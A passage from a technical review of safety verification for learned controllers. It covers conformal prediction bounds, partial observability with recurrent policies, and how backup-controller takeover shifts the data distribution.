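*Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (2025) scores complete runs of a controller in its environment. This procedure would also cover a recurrent policy, because it doesn't use the controller's internals. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) bounds the failure probability of each step separately. The simplest way to combine these bounds is to add them, so 50 steps at 0.1% each give a failure bound of 5% for the run. The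 paper also uses a more efficient bound for whole sequences.

Some recent work applies conformal prediction to partial observability. *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (2026) uses it for an agent that acts on its belief and must reach a goal while avoiding unsafe states. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) uses it to decide when a backup controller should take over from a robot that is about to spill a bottle. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) uses it because earlier methods for blocking unsafe actions in POMDPs assume that the agent computes a belief before it acts, which a recurrent policy typically doesn't do. These methods don't determine which hidden states are feasible for a given recurrent policy, and Marzari and colleagues still list this as an open problem.

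Feedback can also undermine conformal prediction, which assumes that new data resemble the recorded data. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) notes that data from systems under feedback control often violate this assumption. Suppose a tester records runs without a backup controller, uses them to choose when the controller should take over, and then switches it on. From the first takeover onwards, the agent's observations and memories differ from those in the recorded runs, so the tester would have to record new runs with the backup controller in place.
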